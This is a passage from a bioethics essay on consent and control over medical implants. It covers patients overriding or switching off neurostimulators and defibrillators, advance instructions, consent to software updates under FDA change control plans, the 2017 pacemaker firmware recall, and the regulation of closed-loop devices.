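She may still need an override, as another of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's examples shows. Aircraft carry systems that steer them away from each other when they are about to collide. Pilots normally defer to the system in a split-second emergency, but they can override it, for instance when the other aircraft's pilot has obviously overridden his. The pilot then has a reason to act that the system does not take into account. A patient's override likewise lets her act on reasons that her implant cannot detect.

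The theory does not specify whose reasons should count when people disagree. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that they be human reasons, and accept that a system could meet both conditions while pursuing a bad goal. Writers on medicine have done little to settle this. Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023), in *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, reviewed 42 publications and found no robust version of the concept for health. Two thirds discussed it in only a paragraph or two. The reviewers counted 25 passages that put clinicians in control and five that put patients in control. They also warn that people may use the phrase as a label to justify a system without asking whether the system should be used at all.

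### A seizure that leaves no time for consent

A responsive neurostimulation (RNS) implant may deliver hundreds of short bursts a day, and patients usually feel none of them. Nobody could consent to each one, and during a seizure the patient may be unconscious. The patient and her clinician still have control over the device, because she has accepted the implant, the clinician has chosen which patterns it treats, and both can change their minds later. Hille and colleagues cite an argument about surgical robots that doctors may have to give up meaningful human control in some emergencies for the patient's good, but that is true only if control means being able to intervene at the time.

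Kellmeyer and colleagues describe an alternative that leaves the response to the patient. The device shows her a traffic light, green for no risk of a seizure and red for high risk. On yellow or red, she might stop cycling or come down from a ladder. This lets her decide what to do, but it also makes her responsible for keeping herself safe. Kellmeyer and colleagues cite interviews in which whether people with epilepsy accepted a system that detects and treats seizures depended on whether it noticeably disrupted their daily routines.

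In an invented example, a patient has five seizures a month. Her device shows red for an hour before four of them, and for an hour on 16 other occasions when no seizure follows. It warns her of 80% of her seizures, but only four of its 20 warnings are correct, and she interrupts her day 16 times for nothing. If the device instead responded automatically to the same signals, the 16 false alarms would trigger bursts of stimulation that she would not feel. Automatic treatment is clearly better for her if it works. If it often fails to stop her seizures, she may also want warnings, perhaps only on days when she has to climb a ladder.

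The same implant also provides an answer to when a device should override a person. A clinician can disable the magnet function that lets RNS patients suspend stimulation. If a patient then holds the magnet to her head and stimulation continues, her clinician has overruled her in advance, even though the device seems to have done so. The clinician owes her the same justification as for any other refusal.

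### A dying patient who wants no more shocks

Ruth, a hypothetical 84-year-old patient, has advanced cancer and an implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD). She would accept a sudden death from a heart rhythm problem but does not want painful shocks in her last days. Her ICD can detect a dangerous rhythm but not that she is dying, so it will keep treating her unless somebody intervenes. A clinician can use a programming device to turn off the shocks without surgery and leave the pacing on. In an emergency, staff can tape a magnet over the implant, which in most models suspends shocks while the magnet is in place.

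Professional opinion supports her. In 2010 the Heart Rhythm Society, a US-based body of heart rhythm specialists, published a consensus statement with other medical organisations. Under the statement, a patient capable of deciding may refuse any treatment or have it withdrawn, even if it keeps her alive and whether or not she is dying. The statement treats turning off an ICD as ethically no different from never having implanted it, and as neither assisted suicide nor euthanasia, because the patient dies of her disease. Clinicians who object may decline to take part but must involve a colleague who will help. *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* similarly accepts that a doctor may refuse a lawful intervention for reasons of conscience, as long as this does not harm the patient or discriminate against her.

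The claim that the patient dies of her disease is harder to accept when an implant does an organ's work continuously. People whose hearts barely beat without pacing could die within minutes of a doctor turning it off. The consensus statement applies the same principles to pacing, although many clinicians are less comfortable turning it off. Ruth's request does not raise this difficulty, because turning off the shocks changes nothing unless a dangerous rhythm occurs.

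But her right is of little use if nobody can act on it in time. Patients have no off switch for an ICD, and the shocks may begin at home in the middle of the night. Her clinician therefore needs to raise the subject well before her last days, and whoever cares for her at home should have a magnet and know how to use it.

A published case of a man who was not dying was more difficult. He wanted surgeons to remove his ICD because he found it unattractive and did not believe he needed it, although it had already saved his life twice. After long consultations, they agreed. Four months later, his heart stopped. He survived with help from someone nearby and asked for a new ICD. Unlike Ruth, he was mistaken about what the device did for him. When a patient is mistaken in this way, there is good reason to explain the facts again and to try a step that is easy to undo. The surgeons could have turned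 off the shocks, though that would not have changed how the device looked.

### A patient who wants a better mood

Nadia, also invented, has a stimulator for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), with electrodes that reach the brain's reward circuits. When her clinician raises the current from 3.0 to 3.5 mA, her compulsions stay the same, but she feels cheerful and confident for the first time in years. She asks her clinician to raise it to 4.0 mA and to let her set the current herself.

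One of the researchers whom Muñoz and colleagues interviewed would refuse the second request. This researcher described restrictions that let patients switch such a device on or off but not adjust it, and called them "a wise precaution" because of the potential for self-abuse. Another wondered at what point a better mood becomes a different personality. A patient who controls her own dose could also turn it down before each appointment, so the clinic would never see the effects of her usual dose.

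Nadia can reply that her clinician is no expert on how happy she should be. If 4.0 mA did her no harm, refusing it would be hard to justify. But a doctor has more freedom to decline a request for more treatment, like hers, than to ignore a refusal. According to *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, doctors may recommend only what makes medical sense. Nadia can reject a current that her clinician recommends, but she cannot insist on one that the clinician has good reason to think unsafe.

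The extra stimulation may also be making Nadia want more of it. Her clinician could test this by returning the current to 3.0 mA for two weeks and asking her again, after her partner has described how she behaved at 3.5 mA. Feeling low at 3.0 mA could also influence her answer, but if she still thinks the higher current is worth its risks, the wish is less likely to be a passing effect of the stimulation. The clinician might then try a small increase for a month while her partner watches for sleepless nights and reckless spending. Giving Nadia sole control would be much riskier, because each increase could weaken the judgement she needs to decide on the next one.

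### A wish to stop during a relapse

Elena, a hypothetical patient, has a stimulator for severe depression. After a good year she relapses, tells her psychiatrist that the implant has never worked, and asks for it to be turned off that day.

The patient is wrong about the past year, and depression often makes people remember their lives as worse than they were. But she may be right that the implant is not working now. The psychiatrist should check the battery, the leads and the settings before treating her request as a symptom.

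Depression does not by itself make a person incapable of deciding. Doctors usually ask whether the patient can understand the relevant information, appreciate that it applies to her, weigh the options and express a choice. If Elena understood everything about the implant but could not believe that any treatment could help her, her capacity would be in serious doubt. If she does have capacity, her refusal stands even if it is a mistake, though the psychiatrist can ask her to wait a week or to reduce the current gradually.

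The psychiatrist can turn the stimulator back on in seconds, but while it is off, Elena's depression may deepen and she might kill herself. Leaving the device on for another week is easier to undo, but it still harms her by giving her brain stimulation she does not want. If the psychiatrist overrides her wish because she lacks capacity, the override should last only until a date they both know, when somebody assesses her again.

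Richter suggests that a stimulator for depression should ask for the patient's approval before it stimulates, but concedes that this may be impractical several times a day and would depend on the patient being willing to activate it. Elena would not be willing during a relapse, so a device that needed her approval would stop treating her when she was most ill. A device that runs until she objects would keep treating her without any effort on her part, and she could still stop it.

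### A family and a clinician who disagree

George, a hypothetical 76-year-old patient, has Parkinson's disease and dementia, and can no longer follow an explanation of his treatment. His wife says that stimulation makes him restless and that he shouts at night, and she wants the current lowered. His neurologist fears that less current would leave him too stiff to swallow safely.

When George can no longer decide for himself, the instructions he gave while he still could come first in many legal systems, followed by the decision of a person he appointed or whom the law designates. That person should choose what George would have chosen or, if nobody can tell, what is best for him. His wife does not gain authority over the implant just by living with him, nor does his neurologist by being an expert.

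Part of the dispute is about facts. George's wife knows what happens at night, and the neurologist can better predict what a lower current would do. They could lower the current at night for two weeks while his wife keeps a diary and a therapist tests his swallowing. If they still disagree, the remaining question is whether George would mind the restlessness more than the stiffness. His wife probably knows this better than the neurologist does, though relatives often misjudge what a patient would want, and she is also short of sleep. An ethics committee can mediate, and a court can decide if mediation fails. George's own reactions count throughout, because a setting can still make him suffer even though he cannot discuss it.

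Muñoz and colleagues suggest preparing for such conflicts early. When a patient consents to treatment, she and her clinician would discuss when each of them may intervene, and she could name a close caregiver to help adjust the stimulation or seek medical care. One researcher they interviewed wanted clinicians to need the patient's permission every time they accessed the device. This would protect a patient who can decide, but it would leave nobody able to change George's settings once he lost capacity. Another wanted doctors to have a button for turning the stimulation down remotely in an emergency, but also worried about doctors controlling patients from a distance. The rules for access therefore need to specify who takes over when the patient can no longer give permission.

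Hille and colleagues ask whether relatives should have a larger role in controlling such systems, but leave the question open. George's wife should be able to report when his settings are harming him and get them reviewed promptly. She has a weaker claim to set the dose, because she has no special knowledge of which current is safe.

### Which considerations matter most

Lack of time justifies letting a device act without asking the patient, but only when there is no time to ask. A patient who cannot consent to a burst of stimulation during a seizure can later decide that she wants the implant to treat fewer patterns of brain activity. Leaving her out of that decision would need a different justification.

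Reversibility is easy to misjudge, because turning off a current does not always undo its effects. Anyone who relies on reversibility should compare what could go wrong under each option, including changing nothing, before someone reverses it. If the patient's choice and the clinician's are both safe to try, there is a good case for trying the patient's first, since she has to live with the result.

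Having better information seldom justifies giving one person the whole decision. George's wife and his neurologist each know things the other does not, and neither can settle the matter alone. Identifying which fact they disagree about and who can check it is more useful than choosing between them.

Distorted judgement is the consideration most open to abuse, since anyone who dislikes a patient's choice can call it a symptom. A clinician who thinks a patient's judgement is distorted should have evidence besides the choice itself, such as her being unable to say what will happen if the device stops, or her wish disappearing when the current changes. Clinicians should also look for distortion when a patient agrees with them, even though they then have less reason to question the patient's judgement. A manic patient who is delighted with his stimulator may have less capacity than a gloomy one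 who wants it off.

Capacity should carry the most weight when the considerations conflict. If a patient has capacity and wants to refuse treatment, clinicians should respect her decision. Time, reversibility and information affect only how they carry it out, such as how long they ask her to wait. If she lacks capacity, they should turn next to what she decided in advance.

### Binding advance instructions

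Richter discusses a 62-year-old Dutch man who had DBS for Parkinson's disease. When the stimulator was on, he was in a manic state that medication could not control, and his doctors judged him unable to make decisions. He could make decisions when it was off, but he was severely disabled. The doctors switched it off and asked him what he wanted. He chose to have it on and agreed in writing to remain in psychiatric care. Richter quotes Glannon's view that the man made an autonomous decision that would take away his autonomy, including his capacity to choose later whether to continue.

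Ethicists call an agreement of this kind a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The case for making it binding runs as follows:

1. A person who can decide now may foresee that illness or stimulation will impair her judgement later.
2. Her present decision reflects her values better than one she would make while impaired.
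3. Respecting her autonomy means respecting it over her whole life, including her right to plan for such periods.
4. Clinicians should therefore follow her earlier instructions, even if she objects at the time.

The objection is that this lets an earlier self rule the later self who will feel the effects. The later self's values may have changed for reasons unrelated to illness, and the earlier self may have misjudged what the new state would be like. People often expect a disability to be worse than those who live with it find it, and someone who has never been manic can hardly know how she will feel about it.

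The objection succeeds where the later person can still make decisions, because she can change her mind about an old instruction as she can about anything else. Richter reaches a similar conclusion about personality changes. He thinks advance instructions suit an irreversible coma and might help with untreatable mania. But he thinks removing the implant would be too intrusive if only the patient's personality has changed, even if she had asked for that beforehand.

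The objection is weaker when the later person lacks capacity, because somebody has to decide for her, and her own earlier decision is usually a better guide than a relative's guess. But some instructions deserve more weight than others. The Dutch patient had experienced both states before he chose, whereas someone who writes instructions before surgery has to imagine one of them. An instruction that leads to a brief, reversible change also requires less confidence than one that permanently takes away something the later person enjoys.

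Nadia could write a fairly safe instruction. If her partner and her psychiatrist both believe she is manic, the psychiatrist returns the current to 3.0 mA for two weeks, even if she protests, and then asks her again. The instruction expires after a year unless she renews it. She could also have the device lower the current when it detects mania, but it might misclassify ordinary happiness as mania, so letting two people who know her decide is safer.

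### Stopping and adjusting

Ruth and Elena want to stop a treatment, while Nadia wants to change one. The case for a right to stop is stronger, mainly because it is a right to refuse. A patient who refuses treatment asks other people only to leave her body alone, whereas a patient who wants a different dose needs a clinician to approve it and a device to deliver it, and nobody may have tested that dose.

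Stopping also takes less expertise than adjusting the device. A patient has to know what each level of current does to choose a better one, but to stop she usually needs to know only what her illness is like without treatment, which she has often experienced. She can also use an off switch when she has lost confidence in everyone else who controls the device. Richter calls for an off switch and cites Gilbert's view that a patient should be able to deactivate or disengage from an implant at any time, even if it works well.

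Some implants are dangerous to stop. A person whose heart depends on a pacemaker may die at once if it stops, and a person with a total artificial heart would. In people who have had Parkinson's for many years, suddenly losing deep brain stimulation can occasionally cause life-threatening rigidity. Abrupt withdrawal from baclofen, a drug for severe muscle stiffness that some implanted pumps deliver, can also be fatal. A patient may also harm others, for example by switching off a tremor stimulator while driving.

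These dangers are reasons to control how a device stops. Patients with adaptive DBS can pause automatic control, which leaves a fixed dose running. Because treatment continues, patients should normally be able to do this immediately and without asking anyone. Turning off stimulation is also safe enough for many people with brain implants to do themselves, but some need a clinician to reduce the dose over days or weeks. Removing the hardware requires an operation, which a surgeon may decline to perform if the risks are too great and switching off the device would end the treatment anyway.

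A competent patient can refuse an implant that is keeping her alive, but she should not be able to turn it off by accident. Her clinician needs time to make sure she understands what will happen, look for other ways to relieve whatever has made the treatment unbearable, and arrange palliative care. The clinician should also agree with her on a date for turning it off, so that these precautions do not amount to refusing her request.

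## Consent when the software changes after surgery

A patient who agrees to an implant also agrees to live with it for years. In an article by Kusterbeck on the ethics of deep brain stimulation (DBS), the clinical ethicist Lauren Sankary says the conversation before surgery should cover the surgical risks, the alternatives, and possible effects on thinking, behaviour and mood. It should also cover programming (which can take about six months), later battery replacements, and who will decide for the patient if she loses the capacity to do so. These topics describe the device as it is when she consents, but its software may be different two years later.

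*Five questions every neurosurgeon should ask before implanting an AI-enabled neural device* (Tavallaii, Di Ieva and DeGaetano, 2026) describes a patient with adaptive deep brain stimulation who is doing well eighteen months after surgery. The algorithm has changed twice since the operation, so the version now running is not the one on the consent form. When the patient asks what will happen if the company is sold, the surgeon cannot answer.

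Their questions follow an ethical framework called the Declaration of Sydney and begin with who designed the algorithm and who can change it. They write that most consent forms treat the device and its algorithm as one thing. They want surgeons to find out whether anyone besides the manufacturer has audited the algorithm, whether the manufacturer tested it on similar patients, and what would trigger an update.

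Tavallaii and colleagues also object that the algorithm makes thousands of decisions that the consent form never listed. This objection is weaker, because a patient who accepts a threshold rule also accepts the doses that follow from it. The difficulty starts when someone changes the rule. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics accepts in its 2019 briefing *Medical implants* that later software changes make long-term outcomes harder to predict, but holds that this uncertainty does not necessarily prevent a patient from giving informed consent. She can agree to something uncertain if she knows roughly what could change and who would decide.

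### Four kinds of change

The software on an implant can change when the manufacturer fixes a security flaw or replaces the controller, when a clinician adjusts the settings, or when a learning controller revises its own rule.

| Change | Who decides now | Can the patient refuse? | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security patch | The manufacturer writes it, the regulator approves it where the law requires, and a clinician installs it | Yes, if it needs a clinic visit; perhaps not if it installs itself | Often not, and going back would reopen the hole |
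| Retuning | The clinician | Yes | Usually at once, by restoring the old settings |
| New controller | The manufacturer, with the regulator's approval | Yes, if a clinician has to install it or turn it on | Only if the old controller is still available |
| Learning inside the device | The manufacturer decides what the controller may learn; the clinician may be able to turn learning off | She can refuse the learning function, but not each change | Only if someone has stored earlier versions of the rule |

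Retuning is the most familiar of these changes, and patients usually agree to it in conversation at the clinic, but it can change the purpose of the treatment. Tavallaii and colleagues point out that only "a parameter and a conversation" separate a stimulator that restores normal movement from one that enhances movement beyond normal. Current regulation does not distinguish between these uses. A clinician who retunes a device for a new purpose therefore needs new consent from the patient, even though she has not changed the software.

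Adaptive deep brain stimulation is a new controller for people who agreed only to continuous stimulation when they had surgery. Their clinician has to turn it on, so they can refuse it, and they can later return to continuous stimulation, as Benjamin Stecher did. They would have much less choice if a manufacturer replaced one adaptive algorithm with another and deleted the first.

The last row of the table is hypothetical for now. A patient could agree to how a controller learns and to its limits, but not to the rule it would eventually produce.

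### Approving changes before they exist

Since a law of December 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve a list of future changes along with a device, so that the manufacturer does not need new permission for each one. The FDA calls this list, and the tests that go with it, a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how a plan works for devices that use artificial intelligence:

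1. The manufacturer describes each planned change. The changes should be few, specific and testable, and must keep the device within its intended use. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to make changes, whether software will install them automatically, and whether every device will get the same version or each will adapt to its patient.
2. It sets out the test method. This covers how it will collect data and retrain the algorithm, what score a new version must reach, and how it will install the update and inform users. It keeps the test data separate from the training data and compares the new version with both the original and the most recent one.
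3. It assesses the impact, meaning the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.
4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to sell the device. If they cannot agree on the plan, the manufacturer can withdraw it and the FDA may still authorise the device.
5. When the manufacturer later makes a planned change, it runs the agreed tests. If the new version passes, the manufacturer can release it without another application. If the version fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it records the result and does not release the change.
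6. A significant change that is outside the plan, or that the manufacturer has not tested as agreed, will usually need a new application.

The latest version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), keeps the same three parts: planned changes, method and impact assessment. It also includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). Both versions concern artificial intelligence, so they probably do not cover a simple threshold controller. The law also allows change control plans for other devices, and FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists final guidance on plans for medical devices in general among its priorities.

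A hypothetical epilepsy implant shows what an approved plan for software changes can and cannot guarantee. Its algorithm detects 90% of seizures and makes 20 false detections a day. The FDA approves a plan to retrain the algorithm, on condition that false detections fall and the average detection rate stays at 88% or more. The manufacturer tests a new version on recordings from 1,000 patients. False detections fall to 12 a day and the average detection rate is 89%, so the version passes.

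But suppose the detection rate rises from 90% to 91% in 900 of those patients and falls from 90% to 71% in the other 100. The average is still 89%, but the device now misses 29% of the seizures in those 100 patients, up from 10%. In the December 2024 text, the FDA asks how a manufacturer would identify a drop in performance in particular groups of patients. That should help if the 100 share a trait that somebody thinks to check, such as age or the location of their seizures. Otherwise, the tests may not reveal which patients the update will harm.

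The same text allows for changes that software makes automatically, which would include learning inside the device. The FDA accepts that these changes are more complex and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on what the software may change. For an adaptive stimulator, a boundary might allow the controller to move a threshold by up to 10% but never to alter the treatment limits. The FDA also encourages implant makers to consult it early about their plans.

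### Whether a regulator's approval can replace the patient's consent

A manufacturer could argue that a planned change needs no further consent:

1. Most patients cannot judge an algorithm's code or test results, so they rely on experts.
2. The regulator has judged the planned changes and the tests that each must pass.
3. The patient knew about the plan when she agreed to the implant.
4. She has therefore already accepted any change that follows the plan.

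Patients have to rely on experts for the technical questions, and a regulator is better placed than a surgeon to answer them. The third step is often doubtful. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on research by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who found that only 43 of 794 AI-enabled devices authorised between 2023 and 2025 had an approved plan. About three quarters of the 43 plans reported how users would learn of changes. Of these, 70% relied on the label or the instructions for use, and 30%, or about ten devices, relied on writing to users directly. These figures cover every type of AI-enabled device. A hospital might read the revised instructions for a scanner, but a patient is unlikely to look for new instructions for her brain implant.

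FDA approval of a plan for software updates would not replace a patient's consent, even if every patient knew about the plan. The FDA decides whether a device's benefits outweigh its risks for the people it is meant for, but each patient decides whether to accept those risks. Surgeons must ask each patient before implanting a high-risk device, even though the FDA has to approve it before they can routinely offer it. An update is a much smaller step than an operation, but patients may still differ in how they weigh its effects, as they do with surgery.

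Janet Parsons, the hypothetical financial adviser who values clear speech over steady hands, could be worse off after an update that passed every test. Suppose a new controller reduces tremor by a fifth but makes speech slightly less clear. The device still treats Parkinson's disease, so its intended use has not changed, and most patients may be glad of the update. Janet would not be, and the regulator cannot know this. She can rely on the regulator for the technical judgement, but not for the choice between clearer speech and less tremor.

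### The pacemaker update of 2017

Patients had to decide whether to accept a software change in August 2017, when Abbott released new firmware, the software built into a device's hardware, for pacemakers originally sold by St. Jude Medical. A security company called MedSec had found that someone nearby could send the pacemakers unauthorised commands. According to the FDA's *Firmware Update to Address Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2017), an intruder with commercially available equipment could drain the battery or make the device pace wrongly. The problem affected 465,000 pacemakers implanted in the United States, though the FDA knew of no patients harmed by it.

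The update took about three minutes in a clinic, during which the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats a minute. It then returned to its earlier settings. The FDA published the malfunction rates from St. Jude's previous firmware updates. The last column below shows how many malfunctions those rates would mean across all 465,000 devices.

| Possible malfunction | Rate in earlier updates | Expected number if every patient had the update |
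|---|---|---|
| The old firmware reloads because the update is incomplete | 0.161% | About 750 |
| The device loses its programmed settings | 0.023% | About 107 |
| The device loses diagnostic data | None reported | None |
| The device stops working completely | 0.003% | About 14 |

A total failure was therefore very unlikely for any one patient, but there was no figure for the risk of an attack to weigh against it. CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), an advisory from the US government's cybersecurity agency, gives some idea of that risk. Researchers had publicly demonstrated an attack but had not released the code, and an attacker would have needed considerable skill and had to be close to the patient.

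The FDA advised against precautionary removal of the pacemakers. It asked doctors to discuss the update at each patient's next routine visit and decide whether it was suitable, taking into account the patient's reliance on pacing, the device's age and the patient's preferences. For patients who depended on the pacemaker, it asked doctors to consider doing the update where staff could provide temporary pacing and a replacement device. The American Hospital Association (2017) passed similar advice on to hospitals.

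The FDA told patients to consult their doctors about when they should receive the update, but it told doctors to determine whether patients should receive it. CISA left the decision to the physician's judgement after a discussion with the patient. Neither agency formally gave the decision to patients, but they could refuse the update because Abbott could not install it remotely.

That was a reasonable way to handle the decision. A patient whose heart would barely beat without pacing might refuse the update because it carried a small risk of sudden failure, while one who rarely needed pacing had less to fear from it. Someone due for a new pacemaker within a few months could wait, because devices made from 28 August already had the new firmware. Refusing also put few other people at risk, because an attacker would have had to approach that particular patient.

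An urgent fault would call for a different procedure. If a bug could stop pacemakers without warning, patients would die while waiting for 465,000 routine appointments to be completed. A remote update would be faster, but patients might get no chance to ask questions, and those who depended on pacing would be far from emergency equipment if the update failed.

### Broad consent, renewed consent and keeping the old version

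Under broad consent, a patient agrees before surgery to certain kinds of future change. Researchers use a similar arrangement when people donate tissue for unspecified future studies. Broad consent lets the manufacturer repair faults quickly and spares the patient repeated decisions. The summary of a change control plan could serve as the list of changes she accepts, if someone rewrote it in plain language and explained it to her.

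The main objection to broad consent is that the patient does not know what she is agreeing to. This is persuasive when the consent form is open-ended, covering "all future improvements" for example, and less so when it describes the changes and sets limits. Patient X, whose self-learning implant began stimulating her reward circuits, had agreed to an adaptive device but not to that stimulation. Broad consent is also a poor way to authorise new uses of brain recordings. Tavallaii and colleagues note that a manufacturer may reanalyse old recordings with better models, and that a patient who signs today cannot foresee what those models will infer about her in 2030.

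Patients can also feel pressured to give broad consent. In Kusterbeck's article, the medical ethicist John Banja calls DBS a last-resort technology and says that people who want it may be desperate. Such a patient may sign any clause about software if she believes she would be denied the operation for objecting. Her surgeon can reduce this pressure by telling her which future changes she can decline without losing treatment.

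Renewed consent means asking the patient again before each change. She can judge a real update instead of an imagined one, and by then she knows what living with the implant is like. But if a manufacturer issued four updates a year, she would face 40 requests in ten years and would probably stop reading them. Clinics would have to find time for every conversation, and urgent repairs would be delayed for patients who did not reply. Some patients, like George with his dementia, will have lost the capacity to decide, so somebody else would have to answer for them.

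Clinicians can avoid most of this burden by asking for consent again only when a change affects something the patient would want to weigh. The clearest cases are changes to the goal of treatment, its likely side effects, the patient's ability to pause or adjust it, or who receives their data. If a patch affects none of these, clinicians need only notify the patient, unless installing it carries a serious risk, as it did for some pacemaker patients in 2017.

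Consent means little, however, if the only alternative is a device that no longer works properly. A right to keep the earlier software version, or return to it, gives the patient a real alternative. American manufacturers currently have no general duty under FDA guidance to offer either option. In its nonbinding December 2024 guidance, the FDA gives manufacturers example questions to consider, such as whether users will be able to opt out of an update and whether the manufacturer has a plan to restore the previous version.

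Manufacturers would object to the cost of maintaining many versions. If patients could accept or decline each of four updates separately, there could be 16 combinations of software to test and repair. If they had to take updates in order but could stop at any point, there would be five versions. If they had a right to go back only one step, the manufacturer would have to maintain only the current version and the one before it, which seems manageable for a company that sells brain implants.

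A manufacturer should not have to reinstall old software that it knows can deliver a dangerous dose, but it could still offer a fixed setting or another fallback mode instead of making the patient accept the new controller. Reinstalling the old version also will not always restore the old results. If a patient's Parkinson's has progressed, settings that suited her two years ago may now leave her stiff.

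Renewed consent for a new controller works best with a trial period. The clinician could record how the patient moves and speaks with the old version, install the new one, and compare the two after a month. The patient would then choose between them, and the clinic would keep the old version available for a year. The ADAPT-PD trial compared Medtronic's two adaptive modes in a similar way, so the method is practical. A controller that learns would need a similar arrangement, with stored copies of its earlier rules and regular dates on which the patient could return to one.

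### Changes that nobody notices

A right to return to the earlier software doesn't help a patient who does not know that anything has gone wrong. Tavallaii and colleagues consider unnoticed failures the most dangerous kind. An algorithm can gradually become less accurate while still reporting high confidence, and unlike with a crash, neither the patient nor the surgeon may notice for months. They want surgeons to know, before operating, what monitoring would catch such a decline, who is responsible for that monitoring, and what the plan is if a decline happens.

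Those questions also belong in the consent conversation. In the invented case, Martin, the retired postman, blamed his disease for his slower walking while a learning controller reduced his dose. If his clinician had told him before surgery that the controller could do this, he would have had a reason to call her. He could also have asked to go without the learning function if nobody was going to check his walking.

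Monitoring should measure something other than the controller's own signal, which looked good throughout Martin's decline. For adaptive DBS, a short walking and speech test before an update and again a month later would be enough. The clinic could also ask someone who lives with the patient whether they have noticed any changes. A poor result would not prove that the update caused the problem, but returning to the old version for a few weeks would help the clinic find out.

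### When the manufacturer ends support

A manufacturer can also stop maintaining an implant. Second Sight's Argus II, a retinal implant, gave some blind people limited vision, but they lost support after the programme ended. According to Tavallaii and colleagues, the collapse of Nuvectra in 2019 left people with its spinal cord stimulators in a similar position. They argue that such cases are to be expected when companies depend on venture funding, since investors may plan for a much shorter period than a patient's lifetime.

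Patients have the least control over the end of software support, because they can neither refuse nor reverse it. The implant may keep working for a while, but nobody will fix new security holes, and clinics may be unable to replace the equipment that programs it. A person with Parkinson's could then be stuck with settings that become less suitable every year. A right to keep the old software would not help her, because the old software would be all she had.

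A surgeon can at least tell the patient, before she agrees to the operation, that the manufacturer might fail and stop maintaining the device. Tavallaii and colleagues suggest asking whose name will be on the maintenance contract in 2035. A company's promise to maintain the device for life is worth little if it goes bankrupt, so a better answer would be an arrangement that doesn't depend on the company's survival. For example, the manufacturer could deposit its software and programming tools with an independent body and set aside money for repairs or for removing the implant.

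Such arrangements have drawbacks. Another company would need the skill and legal permission to use the deposited software, and money held in reserve cannot be spent on research. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics notes that most medical technology businesses in Britain are small or medium-sized, and that innovation for small groups of patients can lag. A strict requirement might discourage the firms most likely to help people with rare conditions. If those patients have no alternative, they may reasonably accept an implant with an uncertain future, provided somebody has told them what they would lose if the company closed. A patient who can choose between two similar stimulators has good reason to prefer the one her clinic could still program without the manufacturer.

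## What regulators and ethics committees examine today

A company needs permission to sell an implant, and researchers need permission to test one on people. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a high-risk device. In the European Union, the company needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that national authorities appoint and supervise. In both places, a research ethics committee must review a trial before it begins. Each body applies a different standard, which affects what input it considers.

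| Body | What it decides | Standard | Kinds of input it mainly looks at |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Whether a company may sell the implant, and with what instructions | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | Seeing the data, adjusting, stopping, the range of possible limits, software changes |
| EU notified body | Whether the implant meets the EU's safety and performance requirements | Risks are acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient | Much the same |
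| Research ethics committee | Whether a trial may begin and continue | Reasonable risks, fair recruitment and informed consent | Reporting effects, stopping (including leaving the trial), who sees the data |

The last column does not include choosing the treatment goal. All three bodies examine the goal that a manufacturer or research team proposes, but they do not normally ask who should choose it for a particular patient.

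### The American standard

Brain stimulators and implantable cardioverter-defibrillators (ICDs) belong to the FDA's highest risk class, so the manufacturer normally has to provide "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness". Under FDA regulations, a device is reasonably safe if its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as intended, with adequate instructions and warnings. It is effective if it produces clinically significant results in a significant portion of the people it is for.

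The FDA counts instructions and warnings towards a device's safety, so it considers the people who will operate the device. If patients can pause their own stimulation, the FDA considers whether they understand how to do so. Its standard does not settle whether patients should have that control, so an implant can pass whether it gives them no control or a great deal.

US law also bars the FDA from regulating the practice of medicine. The FDA approved the range of limits available in adaptive deep brain stimulation (DBS), but a patient's clinic decides whether her lower limit should be 1.5 or 2.5 mA. This division of work can leave important choices unexamined for years. Clinicians were allowed to program conventional ICD settings, and it took trials such as MADIT-RIT to show that other settings were better for many patients.

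### The FDA's guidance on closed-loop devices

FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology*, issued on 29 September 2023, gives the most detailed account of what the agency wants to know about self-adjusting devices. It draws on a 2015 workshop about devices for critical care, and most of its examples come from hospitals, including anaesthesia machines that respond to the patient's brain activity, ventilators that respond to blood oxygen, and pumps that adjust blood-pressure drugs. The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer can take another approach that satisfies the law.

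The guidance has two limits that matter for implants. The FDA states that parts of it may apply to active implants, including neurostimulators and pacemakers, but that these devices may raise considerations outside its scope, such as long-term use of the automatic function. The guidance is also not intended to give specific recommendations on the machine-learning aspects of a device's design, which the FDA advises manufacturers to discuss with the agency.

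A later passage does ask manufacturers that use machine learning to describe the model, how they trained it, and how well the patients in their data represent those who will use the device, but it sets no score that an algorithm has to reach. For now, the first limit affects more people, because nearly every implant stays in the body for years, while no implant on the market contains a learning controller in the full sense.

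#### Who operates the device

The FDA wants manufacturers to consider early whether physicians, nurses, other clinical staff, patients or carers will operate the device. For example, patients may be able to change the target level. It also wants manufacturers to consider how much training operators will have, how closely clinicians will supervise the patient, and whether technicians can configure the device. An adaptive stimulator has at least two operators, the neurologist who sets the thresholds and the patient who can pause it, and a screen that suits one may confuse the other.

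The application should describe which settings users can change, and in what range and steps. It should also disclose whether the automatic system will set therapeutic objectives itself, such as the target level. This is the closest the FDA comes to asking who chooses the treatment goal. A company that built a depression stimulator that set its own target for mood would have to describe that feature, but the FDA takes no position on whether a device should be able to do this.

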